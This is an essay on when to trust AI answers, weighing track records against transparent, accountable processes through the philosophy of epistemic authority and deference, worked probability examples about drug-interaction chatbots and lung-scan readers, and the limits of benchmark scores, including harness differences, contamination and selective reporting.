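# Process Legitimacy and Track Record as Grounds for Trusting AI Answers

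## What it means to trust a source for its record or for its process

People often ask AI systems questions whose answers they cannot check. The problem is older than computers, since nearly everyone depends on doctors, scientists and reference books for things they could not work out alone. A user can have two different reasons for accepting such an answer. The source may have usually been right before, or the people who build and run it may do so in a way that outsiders can inspect, challenge and correct.

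Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether she can take two drugs together, and it says she can. She is not a pharmacist and could test the answer only by taking both drugs. If a friend asks why she believes it, she might reply that pharmacists have checked the chatbot's answers to thousands of such questions and found nearly all of them right. Or she might reply that the company publishes the sources it uses, that pharmacists supervise the system, and that someone is accountable for mistakes and has to correct them. The first reply leaves out how the chatbot works, and the second leaves out how often it is right. Both replies could be true of the same chatbot, and a sensible patient would want them to be.

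Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, want AI systems both to demonstrate competence and to leave an audit trail of their reasoning that people can rebut. They expect the balance to shift toward examining the reasoning once a system knows more than the people testing it, because its outputs will be harder to score. Evaluators will then have to ask whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. The process they describe is mostly the system's own reasoning, while the patient's second reply was about a wider process that includes the company, the pharmacists and the rules they work under.

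### The main terms

An epistemic authority is a source whose word gives others a strong reason to believe something, because the source is better placed than they are to know it. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022), a survey of the philosophical debate, distinguishes real authorities from those who merely pass for them, such as charlatans. The advantage has to be substantial, so someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority is also limited to a particular subject and time. If a doctor whose advice has always been sound one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating that doctor as an authority.

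Deference means believing or acting on a source's answer without working the matter out oneself. Philosophers disagree about how far deference should go. Some defend preemption, the view that an authority's answer should replace the listener's own reasons.

Reliability is a source's tendency to give right answers, whether or not anyone has measured it. A track record is an estimate of reliability, based on the share of the source's past answers to a stated kind of question that were right. This estimate can make a source look better than it is. Grundmann points out in *Experts* that a person who suspends judgment on nearly everything may hold very few false beliefs and still be useless to consult. Similarly, a chatbot that answered only the easy drug questions would score well, so its track record means little without a count of the questions it declined.

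Process legitimacy is the standing a source has because its answers come from a procedure that is transparent, accountable, open to challenge and correctable. This definition does not require the answers to be accurate. Such a procedure may catch errors, but whether it does is a separate factual question.

### Reliance and trust

People say they trust their doctor and their alarm clock. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that these are different attitudes. In her best-known example, Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits. Trusting him would have meant relying on his good will towards them and accepting that they would be vulnerable if it ran out. Reliance can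 also outlast trust. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers who no longer trust the people around them may still have to buy food there, and may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

Few philosophers now accept the part about good will as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry collects the objections. People seem to trust strangers without assuming any good will, and a confidence trickster depends on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley replaced good will with commitment. On her account, trusting people to do something means taking them to be committed to doing it and relying on them to meet that commitment. On "risk-assessment" views, trusting someone is simply judging that the risk of relying on them is low, but critics say this erases Baier's distinction.

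Whether a machine can be trusted depends largely on which of these accounts of trust one accepts. Ryan (2020) examines them in *In AI We Trust*, a reply to a European Commission expert group that had called for trustworthy AI. A user can have confidence in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. Risk-assessment accounts count this as trust, but Ryan regards it as only reliance. Richer accounts also require that the trusted party have a motive or a sense of obligation and be capable of betrayal, and AI does not meet these requirements. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who make and use it.

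Other accounts leave more room for trusting AI systems. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, hold that trust is appropriate only toward something it is appropriate to treat as a person, and they take no position on whether an AI system could ever be one. They argue that Anthropic can consistently speak of trusting its model Claude because it describes Claude as something like a person. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to be safe because it has no agency, so they argue that its defenders should speak of reliability, as they would with a calculator. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that a tool can be trustworthy, because its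 functions bring norms with them and it can be disposed to meet those norms. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations in the sense this requires.

C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* challenges Baier in a different way. Nguyen thinks climbers literally trust their ropes, and walkers the ground, because they have stopped asking whether these things will hold. When the rope or the ground gives way, they feel something sharper than disappointment, close to what people feel when their own memory fails them. Sanford Goldberg has suggested that anger at a failed device is really anger at its manufacturer. Nguyen answers that this cannot fully explain the anger, since a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know about that rope and its history of use, and since the makers of some machine-learning systems no longer fully understand them.

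Nguyen's sense of trust describes the state of mind of many chatbot users fairly well, but it leaves open whether they are wise to trust this way. Nobody in this dispute denies that the patient depends on the chatbot or that a wrong answer could hurt her. *Of Opaque Oracles*, a paper forthcoming in *Synthese*, uses the protein-structure program AlphaFold2 to argue that scientists can depend on an opaque system without the trust between people that some philosophers think this requires. So the patient can have good grounds for relying on a chatbot even if Ryan is right about trust. Ryan's view does affect whom she should complain to if the answer was wrong. If a machine cannot betray anyone, only people can be blamed, and she will want to know who they are and what they committed to do.

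It seems roughly right that a track record supports reliance on the machine, while a legitimate process supports trust in the people behind it. The division isn't strict, because careful supervision is also some evidence that the machine is accurate, and a company that concealed a bad record would have betrayed its users.

### Two meanings of "a good process"

Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, despite its name, belongs on the side of the track record. *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman 1979) argued that whether a belief is justified depends on what causes it. Suppose Nelson believes a difficult mathematical truth because of muddled reasoning. The belief could not be false, but it is still unjustified because muddled reasoning produced it.

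The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets out Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces a high proportion of true beliefs. Perception, memory and sound reasoning produce mostly true beliefs, while wishful thinking and hasty generalisation often produce false ones. Goldman left the required proportion vague, but it must be well above 50% and need not be 100%. He did not assume that people with justified beliefs can say what justifies them.

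Process legitimacy is a different idea from process reliabilism, which counts a process as good if it usually yields true beliefs, whether or not it is open or answerable. By that standard, a sealed machine can qualify, and a public inquiry with every procedural safeguard fails if it mostly gets things wrong.

In Goldman's theory, a reliable process justifies the beliefs it produces, whether or not anyone has measured its reliability. Laurence BonJour challenged this in 1980 with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. The theory seems to make this belief justified, and BonJour thought it plainly was not. Goldman later replied that people judge such cases using mental lists of processes that have done well or badly in their experience,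 and that clairvoyance, or something very like it, is on the bad list. On that account, an observed record guides people's judgments. If the patient's chatbot were highly accurate but nobody had ever tested it, she would be in much the same position as Norman.

### The silent oracle and the open committee

Two imagined sources illustrate the difference between trusting a record and trusting a process. The silent oracle is a device that answers questions with "yes" or "no". Nobody knows how it works, it gives no reasons, and nobody is accountable for its answers. It was right 99 times in 100 on a long series of drug questions, which pharmacists later settled by other means. The open committee is a group of pharmacists and doctors who follow an exemplary procedure. They publish their evidence and reasons, hear objections and revise their answers. The committee was right 90 times in 100 on the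 same questions.

The example assumes that someone had an independent way to tell which answers were right, since otherwise the two sources could not have been scored. It also assumes that future questions will resemble past ones and that the two sources' mistakes are equally serious. With real systems, each of these assumptions needs an argument.

The oracle's user is better off than Norman because she has evidence that the oracle works. Grundmann discusses a somewhat similar human case, the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who correctly solved many hard problems without having proofs. Grundmann thinks that Ramanujan was an expert despite lacking the understanding that proofs would show, and that lay people should clearly have deferred to him. But other mathematicians could look for the missing proofs, while the oracle's users have nothing comparable to look for.

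By Goldman's standard, both sources could give their listeners justified beliefs, since 90% is well above half, but beliefs taken from the oracle would be better justified. The committee makes ten times as many mistakes, 100 in every 1,000 answers compared with the oracle's 10. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and if their mistakes are independent, the odds in favour of the oracle are 0.99 × 0.10 to 0.01 × 0.90, or 11 to 1. Anyone who still prefers the committee must want something besides the best chance of a true answer. That preference can be rational, because a listener may see from the committee's reasons that it overlooked something about her case, and an objection can get a wrong answer changed for everyone who asks later.

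### Believing, deploying and giving official standing

How much those advantages are worth depends on who is deciding and what they are deciding. The patient wants a true answer to one question. If she cannot follow the committee's reasons and has no time to object to them, it is hard to see how its openness helps her that night, so she should probably believe the oracle. Jäger notes that people choose their authorities more carefully when their lives are at stake, and in her case being more careful seems to mean choosing the source that is wrong less often.

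A hospital that installed one of the two for its staff and asked it 50,000 questions a year would get about 500 wrong answers from the oracle or 5,000 from the committee, so accuracy matters even more to the hospital than it did to the patient. But the hospital also has to find those 500 errors, explain them to the people they harmed and try to prevent more, and a device that nobody understands gives it very little help. Unlike the patient, though, the hospital can rely on the oracle while still doubting it. As the philosopher Richard Holton put it, to rely on something one need only plan on the supposition that it will happen. The hospital could act on the oracle's warnings and have a pharmacist check its reassurances, without ever making up its mind about the device.

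When a public body gives a source official standing, for example by making its answers decide which prescriptions an insurer must pay for, it turns the source's claim to knowledge into power over people, including people who never chose the source and think it is wrong. Jäger's example of someone with both knowledge and power is the head of a fire department, who has the power to give orders because of what he or she knows about fires. People can obey an order without thinking it is right, so the body cannot count on the oracle's accuracy to win their agreement. A patient who loses her treatment will want to know why, and the oracle's 99% accuracy does not tell her whether it is wrong in her case. For that reason, the body could reasonably refuse the oracle official standing and still advise a patient with a single urgent question to believe it.

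## Whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority, and how far to defer

Unlike the patient with the two drugs, a doctor reading a scan usually has her own opinion, and she has to decide what to do with it when a more accurate AI system disagrees. Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), which shaped much of the current debate, defends preemption for human authorities. Whether the doctor should extend it to an AI system depends partly on whether such a system can be an authority.

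### Preemption, from Raz to Zagzebski

Zagzebski modelled her account on the work of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to that of another. His answer, the "service conception", is that authorities exist to help people act on reasons they already have. Suppose two neighbours take a quarrel about a fence to an arbitrator, who should decide it on the considerations that apply to them, such as where the boundary runs. They have good reason to obey if they are more likely to do what those considerations require by following the ruling than by judging for themselves. The ruling then replaces the considerations the arbitrator has weighed, so the neighbours should not weigh it alongside them. In Raz's words, which Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, the ruling "is not just another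 reason to be added to the others".

Zagzebski applies this to belief. A person should treat someone as an authority when she conscientiously judges that believing him is more likely to give her the truth than working the question out herself. The fact that he believes something then replaces her other reasons for or against it. As Jäger explains, she need not ignore those reasons, but her belief should no longer rest on them. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) says her book aims to show that belief on authority, including the teaching authority of the Catholic Church, can be justified even for people who value autonomy.

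Her central argument, also adapted from Raz, is about track records. Someone who always follows a more accurate authority will make mistakes only as often as the authority does, but if she makes exceptions whenever her own reasons seem strong, she risks bringing back some of her own mistakes. The argument does not depend on how the authority reaches its views, or even on whether it is a person. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Zagzebski allowed that an object could serve as the authority.

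### Hauswald's artificial authorities

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that AI systems can be epistemic authorities. This conflicts with the usual view that an authority knows or understands much more than a novice does, because language models, on most accounts, have no beliefs and so neither know nor understand anything. Yet people's dealings with them look much like their dealings with human authorities. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) lists the parallels Hauswald draws: the source has an advantage in knowledge, its workings are opaque to the user, and the user defers to it.

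According to *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025), Hauswald sees three options: deny that language models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs after all, or change the definition of authority. Hauswald changes the definition. On his account, users defer to a system when they take its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough for them to believe what the outputs suggest. Outputs can serve as such signs if they are reliably related to the truth.

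Hauswald's definition may be too broad. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that it would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age, since they are a reliable sign of it. Requiring an authority to answer questions would exclude tree rings, but a calculator would still qualify. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) accepts that result because people understand well enough what a calculator can and cannot do. Bell suspects there may be no fact of the matter about what an epistemic authority is. He suggests leaving the definition unsettled and reasoning about AI systems as if they were human informants, wherever the differences between the two do not affect the question.

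The practical argument for deferring can be stated without settling the definition:

1. On questions of a certain kind, the system is more reliable than the user.
2. People should defer to a source that is more reliable than they are.
3. So the user should defer to the system on questions of that kind.

### Objections to the claim that the system is more reliable

Mizrahi calls language models "bullshit machines", a phrase that goes back to Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as talk produced without concern for whether it is true. He argues that if their outputs are bullshit, they cannot be reliable signs of the truth and do not deserve epistemic respect. Hauswald replied in 2026 in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?" That is a good question, since a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people rely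 on it because its readings match the temperature. Indifference to truth is a bad sign in a person whose answers nobody has checked, but it matters much less once somebody has measured how often the answers are right. It may still be a reason for caution about questions unlike those tested.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that some AI systems could be authorities but that few current ones easily qualify. A system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to notice when they should stop deferring. Lange thinks certain medical imaging systems come close, if they have been through rigorous clinical validation and give doctors a way to question odd results. Most of these requirements concern testing and supervision, so making a model more capable is not enough to meet them.

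### Objections to the claim that reliability is enough

Other critics accept that an AI system may be more accurate than its users but deny that this makes it an authority. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) respond to scholars who thought that high accuracy could oblige people to rely on a system's predictions. They argue that expertise requires understanding, along with intellectual abilities that AI systems do not display. In their view, a person who successfully makes such a system part of her own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. They conclude that questions about trust in AI and any duty to defer should be about this hybrid.

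But not every authority is an expert. Jäger repeats Michel Croce's example of a grandmother who knows little about fish but is still an authority for her grandchild on how they breathe. Majszak and Sartori (2026) rely on a similar distinction in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* when they answer another critic. They say the comparison between AI and human experts was meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since a summary from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich reports that Ferrario and his co-authors allow AI "weak authority" in certain contexts. Their objection is strongest when the user wants to understand something. For example, a medical student learning to read scans gains little from an accurate verdict without an explanation.

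Mizrahi's other argument is that a language model is not an authority worthy of respect, because it cannot take responsibility for what it says and nobody can hold it to account. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

Bell's work suggests the reply that an expert's epistemic job is to supply truths that would otherwise be hard to get. A listener choosing between two experts looks at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them, because these bear on which of them is likely to be right. AI systems cannot be the proper targets of resentment or disappointment, but Bell thinks this does not affect the expert's job. That seems correct about belief, because the lack of anyone to blame does not make the silent oracle's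 next answer less likely to be true. Sparrow and colleagues are more persuasive about action, since a person harmed by a wrong answer needs someone to take responsibility for it.

### Lange's objections to AI preemptionism

Someone who accepts the whole argument still has to decide what deferring involves. One option is to extend preemption to artificial authorities, which Lange calls "AI preemptionism". This is attractive for narrow systems, which do not get tired and can improve faster than a human expert. But Lange argues that several familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system.

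One objection to preemption is that authorities do not know everything. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and set off without explaining why. Bocheński followed, but could not tell whether the instructor had considered Bocheński's reasons. Lange expects AI users not to have this doubt at all, because a system's general success will lead them to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites experiments by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning. This is stronger evidence against careless deference than against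 preemption, under which people should defer only to sources they have good reason to think better than themselves.

Another objection, from Jennifer Lackey, is that preemption can entrench people in irrational communities. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may choose white supremacists as authorities, and under preemption he would then have to set aside any reasons he has for doubting them. Jäger answers that white supremacists are not authorities, since they do not know better, but he concedes that this does not help in practice anyone who has already chosen them. Lange thinks AI makes this entrenchment harder to notice, because AI systems can also select what people read and so shape the evidence people would use to judge those systems.

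Lange adds that AI systems don't show the usual signs of failure. A human expert facing a question beyond her competence may hesitate, contradict herself or break the rules of her profession, whereas an AI system shows no self-doubt and gives no accessible reasoning. This is less true of chatbots that display their reasoning. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that displayed reasoning encourages people to see the system as superior and defer to it more, so it may be a poor substitute for an expert's hesitation.

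The remaining objection is that preemption cuts people off from good reasons. A doctor who drops her own medical reasoning in favour of an opaque verdict, without learning which features the system weighed most heavily, is left with no reasons she can work with. If she does this every day, she may also lose the ability to notice when the system is wrong.

A preemptionist can answer some of these objections. If users think a system is infallible, someone should tell them its error rate, and a hospital might accept some loss of skill in exchange for far fewer mistakes. The point about reasons the authority has not considered is harder to answer, because it applies even to a user who knows exactly how accurate the system is.

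### The total evidence view

Lange's alternative is to treat the system's answer as one reason among others, usually a weighty one, and to combine it with whatever else the user knows. In practice, the user should defer unless one of these conditions holds:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
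- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. If none of the conditions holds, the user defers, while a stricter total evidence view would require her to weigh her own reasons every time. Lange argues that the rule maintains experts' skills, since they have to watch for exceptions, and that it supports human oversight on grounds of accuracy alone.

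### A doctor who disagrees with a more accurate system

Suppose a doctor and an AI system both read images of suspicious patches in the lung. In tests on such images, the system was right 95% of the time and the doctor 80%. Half the patches were cancer, each reader was as accurate on cancers as on harmless patches, and their mistakes were independent. Today the system classifies a patch as cancer, and the doctor thinks it is harmless.

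Under preemption she should believe that the patch is cancer, with the 95% confidence that the system's record supports. Under the stricter total evidence view she should also take her own reading into account. The odds in favour of cancer are then 0.95 × 0.20 to 0.05 × 0.80, or 4.75 to 1, which makes cancer about 83% likely. Both views favour the system's answer, but the chance that the patch is harmless is 5% under preemption and 17% under the total evidence view. On the assumptions of the example, 17% is correct, and the difference could matter to a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy before surgery. When the two readings agree, hers raises the confidence to nearly 99%. Katherine Dormandy argued more generally, about human authorities, that an authority's belief together with an independent reason supports a claim better than the authority's belief alone.

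The track-record argument still has force against a doctor who trusts her own judgement too much. In 1,000 cases the two readings would differ 230 times, and the system would be right in 190 of them. If she always followed the system, she would make 50 mistakes. If she overruled it in a random half of the disagreements, she would make 125. Overruling the system reduces mistakes only if she can identify cases in which she is more likely than the system to be right.

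Now suppose she remembers that this patient once had an operation at that spot, and that the scar could look like a tumour. Suppose also that, among disagreements of this kind, earlier surgery is ten times as common when the patch is harmless as when it is cancer. The odds in favour of cancer drop to 0.475 to 1, so the patch is about twice as likely to be harmless as cancerous. She would still want a biopsy, but she should no longer believe the system, whereas strict preemption would leave her 95% sure of cancer.

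### Which view makes use of the process

The last calculation assumed that the system saw only the image. If it had also read the patient's records, the surgery might already have influenced its answer, and the doctor would then be counting the surgery twice. Jäger doubts that double counting is a general problem for critics of preemption, since learning that an authority holds a view partly because of one's own reason is further evidence. But the doctor cannot use that evidence unless she knows what the system considered, and she cannot learn this from its overall score of 95%.

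On the total evidence view, then, facts about the process are useful to her whenever she disagrees with the system. She needs to know what information it received, which patients its developers tested it on and what errors other hospitals have reported, but she does not need to follow its computations. Supporters of computational reliabilism, the view that a reliable system can justify belief even if it is opaque, could add that a separate score for patients with scars, if someone has compiled one, would help her more than any explanation, and they may well be right.

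Under preemption, facts about the process help the doctor only while she is deciding whether the system is an authority. A preemptionist might say that the system is not an authority on patients with scars. Constantin and Grundmann similarly say that a question falls outside an authority's domain if a layperson has an equally good way to answer it. Their example is an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible on a night when anyone can look up and see that it is not. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose authority when people looked up and saw the comet. Even if limiting the system's domain in this way works, the doctor has to know enough about the system to tell where its domain ends, which is much of what she would need to know under the total evidence view.

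The patient with the two drugs is in a simpler position. Even moderate critics of preemption allow it when a person has no idea of the answer and knows that the authority is highly reliable. But she may know something about herself that the chatbot was not told, such as that her kidneys are weak. She lacks the skill to weigh that fact against the chatbot's answer, so she would do better to follow another of Lange's suggestions and ask again with the missing information included, though she can only do this if she realises it was missing.

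## What a track record shows and when it misleads

The examples so far have assumed an accuracy for each source, such as 95% for the system that reads lung scans. In practice somebody has to measure it, and the people who most need the figure are the least able to measure it themselves. A patient who could tell which of a chatbot's past answers about drugs were right would hardly need the chatbot. Alvin Goldman, who developed process reliabilism, discussed this problem for human experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001).

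### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman imagines a novice listening to two people who both claim expertise and who contradict each other. She has no opinions of her own that she could use to judge between them, but she may have some of the following evidence:

- the arguments each of them gives, and how each handles the other's objections;
- the number of other experts who agree with each;
- other experts' opinions of their competence, including degrees and licences;
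- interests or biases that might distort their views;
- their track records.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's argument is sound. She may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman counts this as some sign of superior knowledge, though he warns that a well-coached witness can give the same impression. It is an even weaker sign in a chatbot, which can produce a fluent rebuttal of almost anything. Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI developers publish many of the test scores for their own systems, so some suspicion of those scores is reasonable too.

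Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. They can seem as hard to use as the experts' arguments, because checking whether an expert was right requires knowing the right answers, which a novice by definition doesn't. Goldman's solution is that a claim can be beyond a novice at one time and obvious to her at another. Very few people in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see the answer. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, novices can infer that she knows something they don't, without learning any astronomy themselves.

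Repairs work the same way. A car owner who had no idea what was wrong with the engine can tell that it now starts. Luck is an unlikely explanation in such cases because there are so many possible wrong answers. Goldman's doctor, for example, has to pick one medicine out of tens of thousands. A source that answers only "yes" or "no", like the silent oracle, needs a longer run of successes to rule out luck, since a tossed coin would get ten such answers right in a row about once in 1,000 attempts.

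Once novices have verified a few experts, they can extend their trust to people those experts train or recommend, so track records also support trust in credentials and in agreement among experts. But Goldman admits that a novice can seldom check the records of the particular experts she must judge. For example, a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

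### Whether novices can judge a record

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that it takes expertise to apply Goldman's criteria, including track record. A driver can see that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. To find out whether her mechanic replaces pads too often, she would need a large sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random. In the long public disputes that interest Levy most, experts disagree even about what counts as a success, as economists and epidemiologists did over pandemic lockdowns. He thinks that where a record is clear and easy to read, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute.

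Levy cites ChatGPT as one example of a success that novices can observe. He has little hope of understanding how it works, but he can easily tell when it has broken down, because it then produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But this only tests whether the product is running. A fluent, plausible and false answer about her two drugs could hurt the patient, and it would look to her just like a true one. Even taking the drugs might not show her whether the answer was true, since a dangerous combination may harm only one patient in fifty.

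Levy concludes that people can use such criteria only to extend their trust from sources they already trust to new ones. That seems right about the patient, who is relying on the pharmacists who marked the chatbot's answers. This limit matters less for her than it would in a dispute about lockdowns, because pharmacists mostly agree about drug interactions and she probably already has reason to trust them. Still, she has somebody's report of a record, and she depends on how that person chose the questions, marked the answers and decided what to publish.

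### Relying on a record too early

*Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) draws on evidence collected by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier that people more readily accept a claim from a source that has been consistently right on the subject. In *Track Records*, Huang uses a computer model to show how this sensible habit can go wrong even when all the records are accurate and everyone can see them.

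In the model, a community of scientists tries to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. They consider six possibilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her opinion, some more carefully than others. She also mixes in the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records. A scientist's record is the average accuracy of her predictions of the next toss. Scientists vary in how selective they are, listening to anywhere from the top 5% of the community to the top half. Huang compared this community with one in which scientists rate each other in the same way but form their opinions from their own tosses alone.

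Averaged over 600 runs, the scientists who listened to the best performers were less accurate than those who worked alone. Their community was also much worse at recognising its most accurate members. Early on, some scientists have good records through luck, and others adopt their opinions, including their mistakes. Soon everyone holds similar opinions, so it is barely possible to identify the most accurate scientists from their later records. Huang gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and two scientists who estimate the figure at 70% and 72%. By the usual statistical standard, it would take about 8,000 tosses to distinguish the difference between their scores from chance.

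The best remedy was for the scientists to ignore the records until the 51st toss, which greatly improved their accuracy. Accuracy improved modestly when half of them chose their informants at random, which gave a few lucky colleagues less influence. Huang concedes that waiting is often impractical. A similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman, in which scientists learn more slowly whom to consult, gave more hopeful results.

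A patient who only listens to a chatbot is not a member of such a community, since her opinions don't feed into anyone else's. The model fits better where the people who evaluate AI systems also learn from them. If pharmacists got most of their knowledge of drug interactions from one chatbot, their agreement with it would no longer be much of a check, and a rival system that corrected one of its mistakes might look wrong to them.

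### How many checks a low error rate needs

Suppose pharmacists check *n* of the chatbot's answers and find no mistakes. If its true error rate is *p* and the checks are independent, the chance of finding no mistakes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the error rate, because at any higher rate the chance of finding no mistakes would be less than 5%. So 300 checks with no mistakes support the claim that the chatbot is wrong less than 1% of the time. Thirty such checks support only the claim that it is wrong less than 10% of the time, and 3,000 are needed to support a claim of less than 0.1%.

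A 1% bound still allows for hundreds of wrong answers a year at a busy hospital. The rule assumes that the checked questions are a random sample of the ones people will ask. If the pharmacists took 30 questions and worded each in ten ways, they might learn little more than they would have from 30 checks. They also have to know the right answers, because a pharmacist who makes the same mistake as the chatbot will mark its answer correct.

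### Averages and rare questions

A large and honest test can still mislead a particular user. Suppose common questions make up 95% of the total, and the chatbot answers 99% of them correctly but only 59% of the rare ones. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 59%, or 97%. The developer can truthfully advertise that figure, but a patient with a rare question faces a 41% chance of error, and rare questions account for more than two-thirds of all the mistakes.

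She needs the figure for questions like hers, and it may not be obvious which questions those are. She is 74, her kidneys are weak, one of the drugs is new, and she typed her question in Portuguese. The chatbot's error rate could vary with each of these facts and with every combination of them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but narrower classes contain fewer past cases. A random sample of 300 questions would include only about 15 of the rare kind in this example. To measure the 59% to within five percentage points, the pharmacists would need about 370 rare questions. They could look for these deliberately or check about 7,400 questions at random.

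It would help if the chatbot said how sure it was of each answer. Its stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. But calibration alone isn't enough. If the chatbot said it was 97% sure of every answer, it could be perfectly calibrated overall and still be no use to the patient with the rare question. She would be much better off if it said 99% for common questions and 59% for rare ones.

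The Brier score, which forecasting tournaments often use, rewards that difference. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence, as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better (Huang subtracts the score from 1, which makes higher better). Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. In the example, the chatbot that is always 97% sure scores 0.0291 and the one that tells the two kinds of question apart scores 0.0215, though both give exactly the same answers. The gap is small because few of the questions are rare ones, and a hospital comparing the two chatbots could easily overlook it.

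### One model, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published that figure in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* alongside a score of 62.7% on the standard setup.

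The difference lay in the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory between requests and how its context is handled. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it selected. The harness adapted to OpenAI's models preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. It cost about $19,000 to run, against $26,000 for the standard one. The gap remained two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

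Both scores are correct. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, so it is better for comparing models, while the adapted setup is probably closer to what a company would build for its customers. A hospital that connects the model to its patient records through its own software has a third setup, which has no track record until someone tests it.

### Why a good score may not carry over

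A score from the right setup can still be a poor guide to new questions if the model saw the test questions in training. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) looked for signs of this in a popular benchmark of real software bugs. They gave models only the written description of a bug, without the code, and asked which file contained it. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time for bugs in the benchmark, but at most 53% for bugs from projects outside it. Memorization is the obvious explanation, though the outside projects may have been harder for some other reason.

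Developers can also choose which results to publish. Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. Publishing only the best of many scores makes a model look better than it is, even if every score is genuine. If 27 versions were equally good and each score were typically off by 5 points, the highest score would on average be about 10 points too high.

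Models can also do worse with real users than on test questions. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025) found that language models given descriptions of medical cases identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time. Members of the public using the models on the same cases did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than a control group. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. But a test that supplies all the relevant facts doesn't measure how well a model answers when a patient forgets to mention something important, such as kidney disease.

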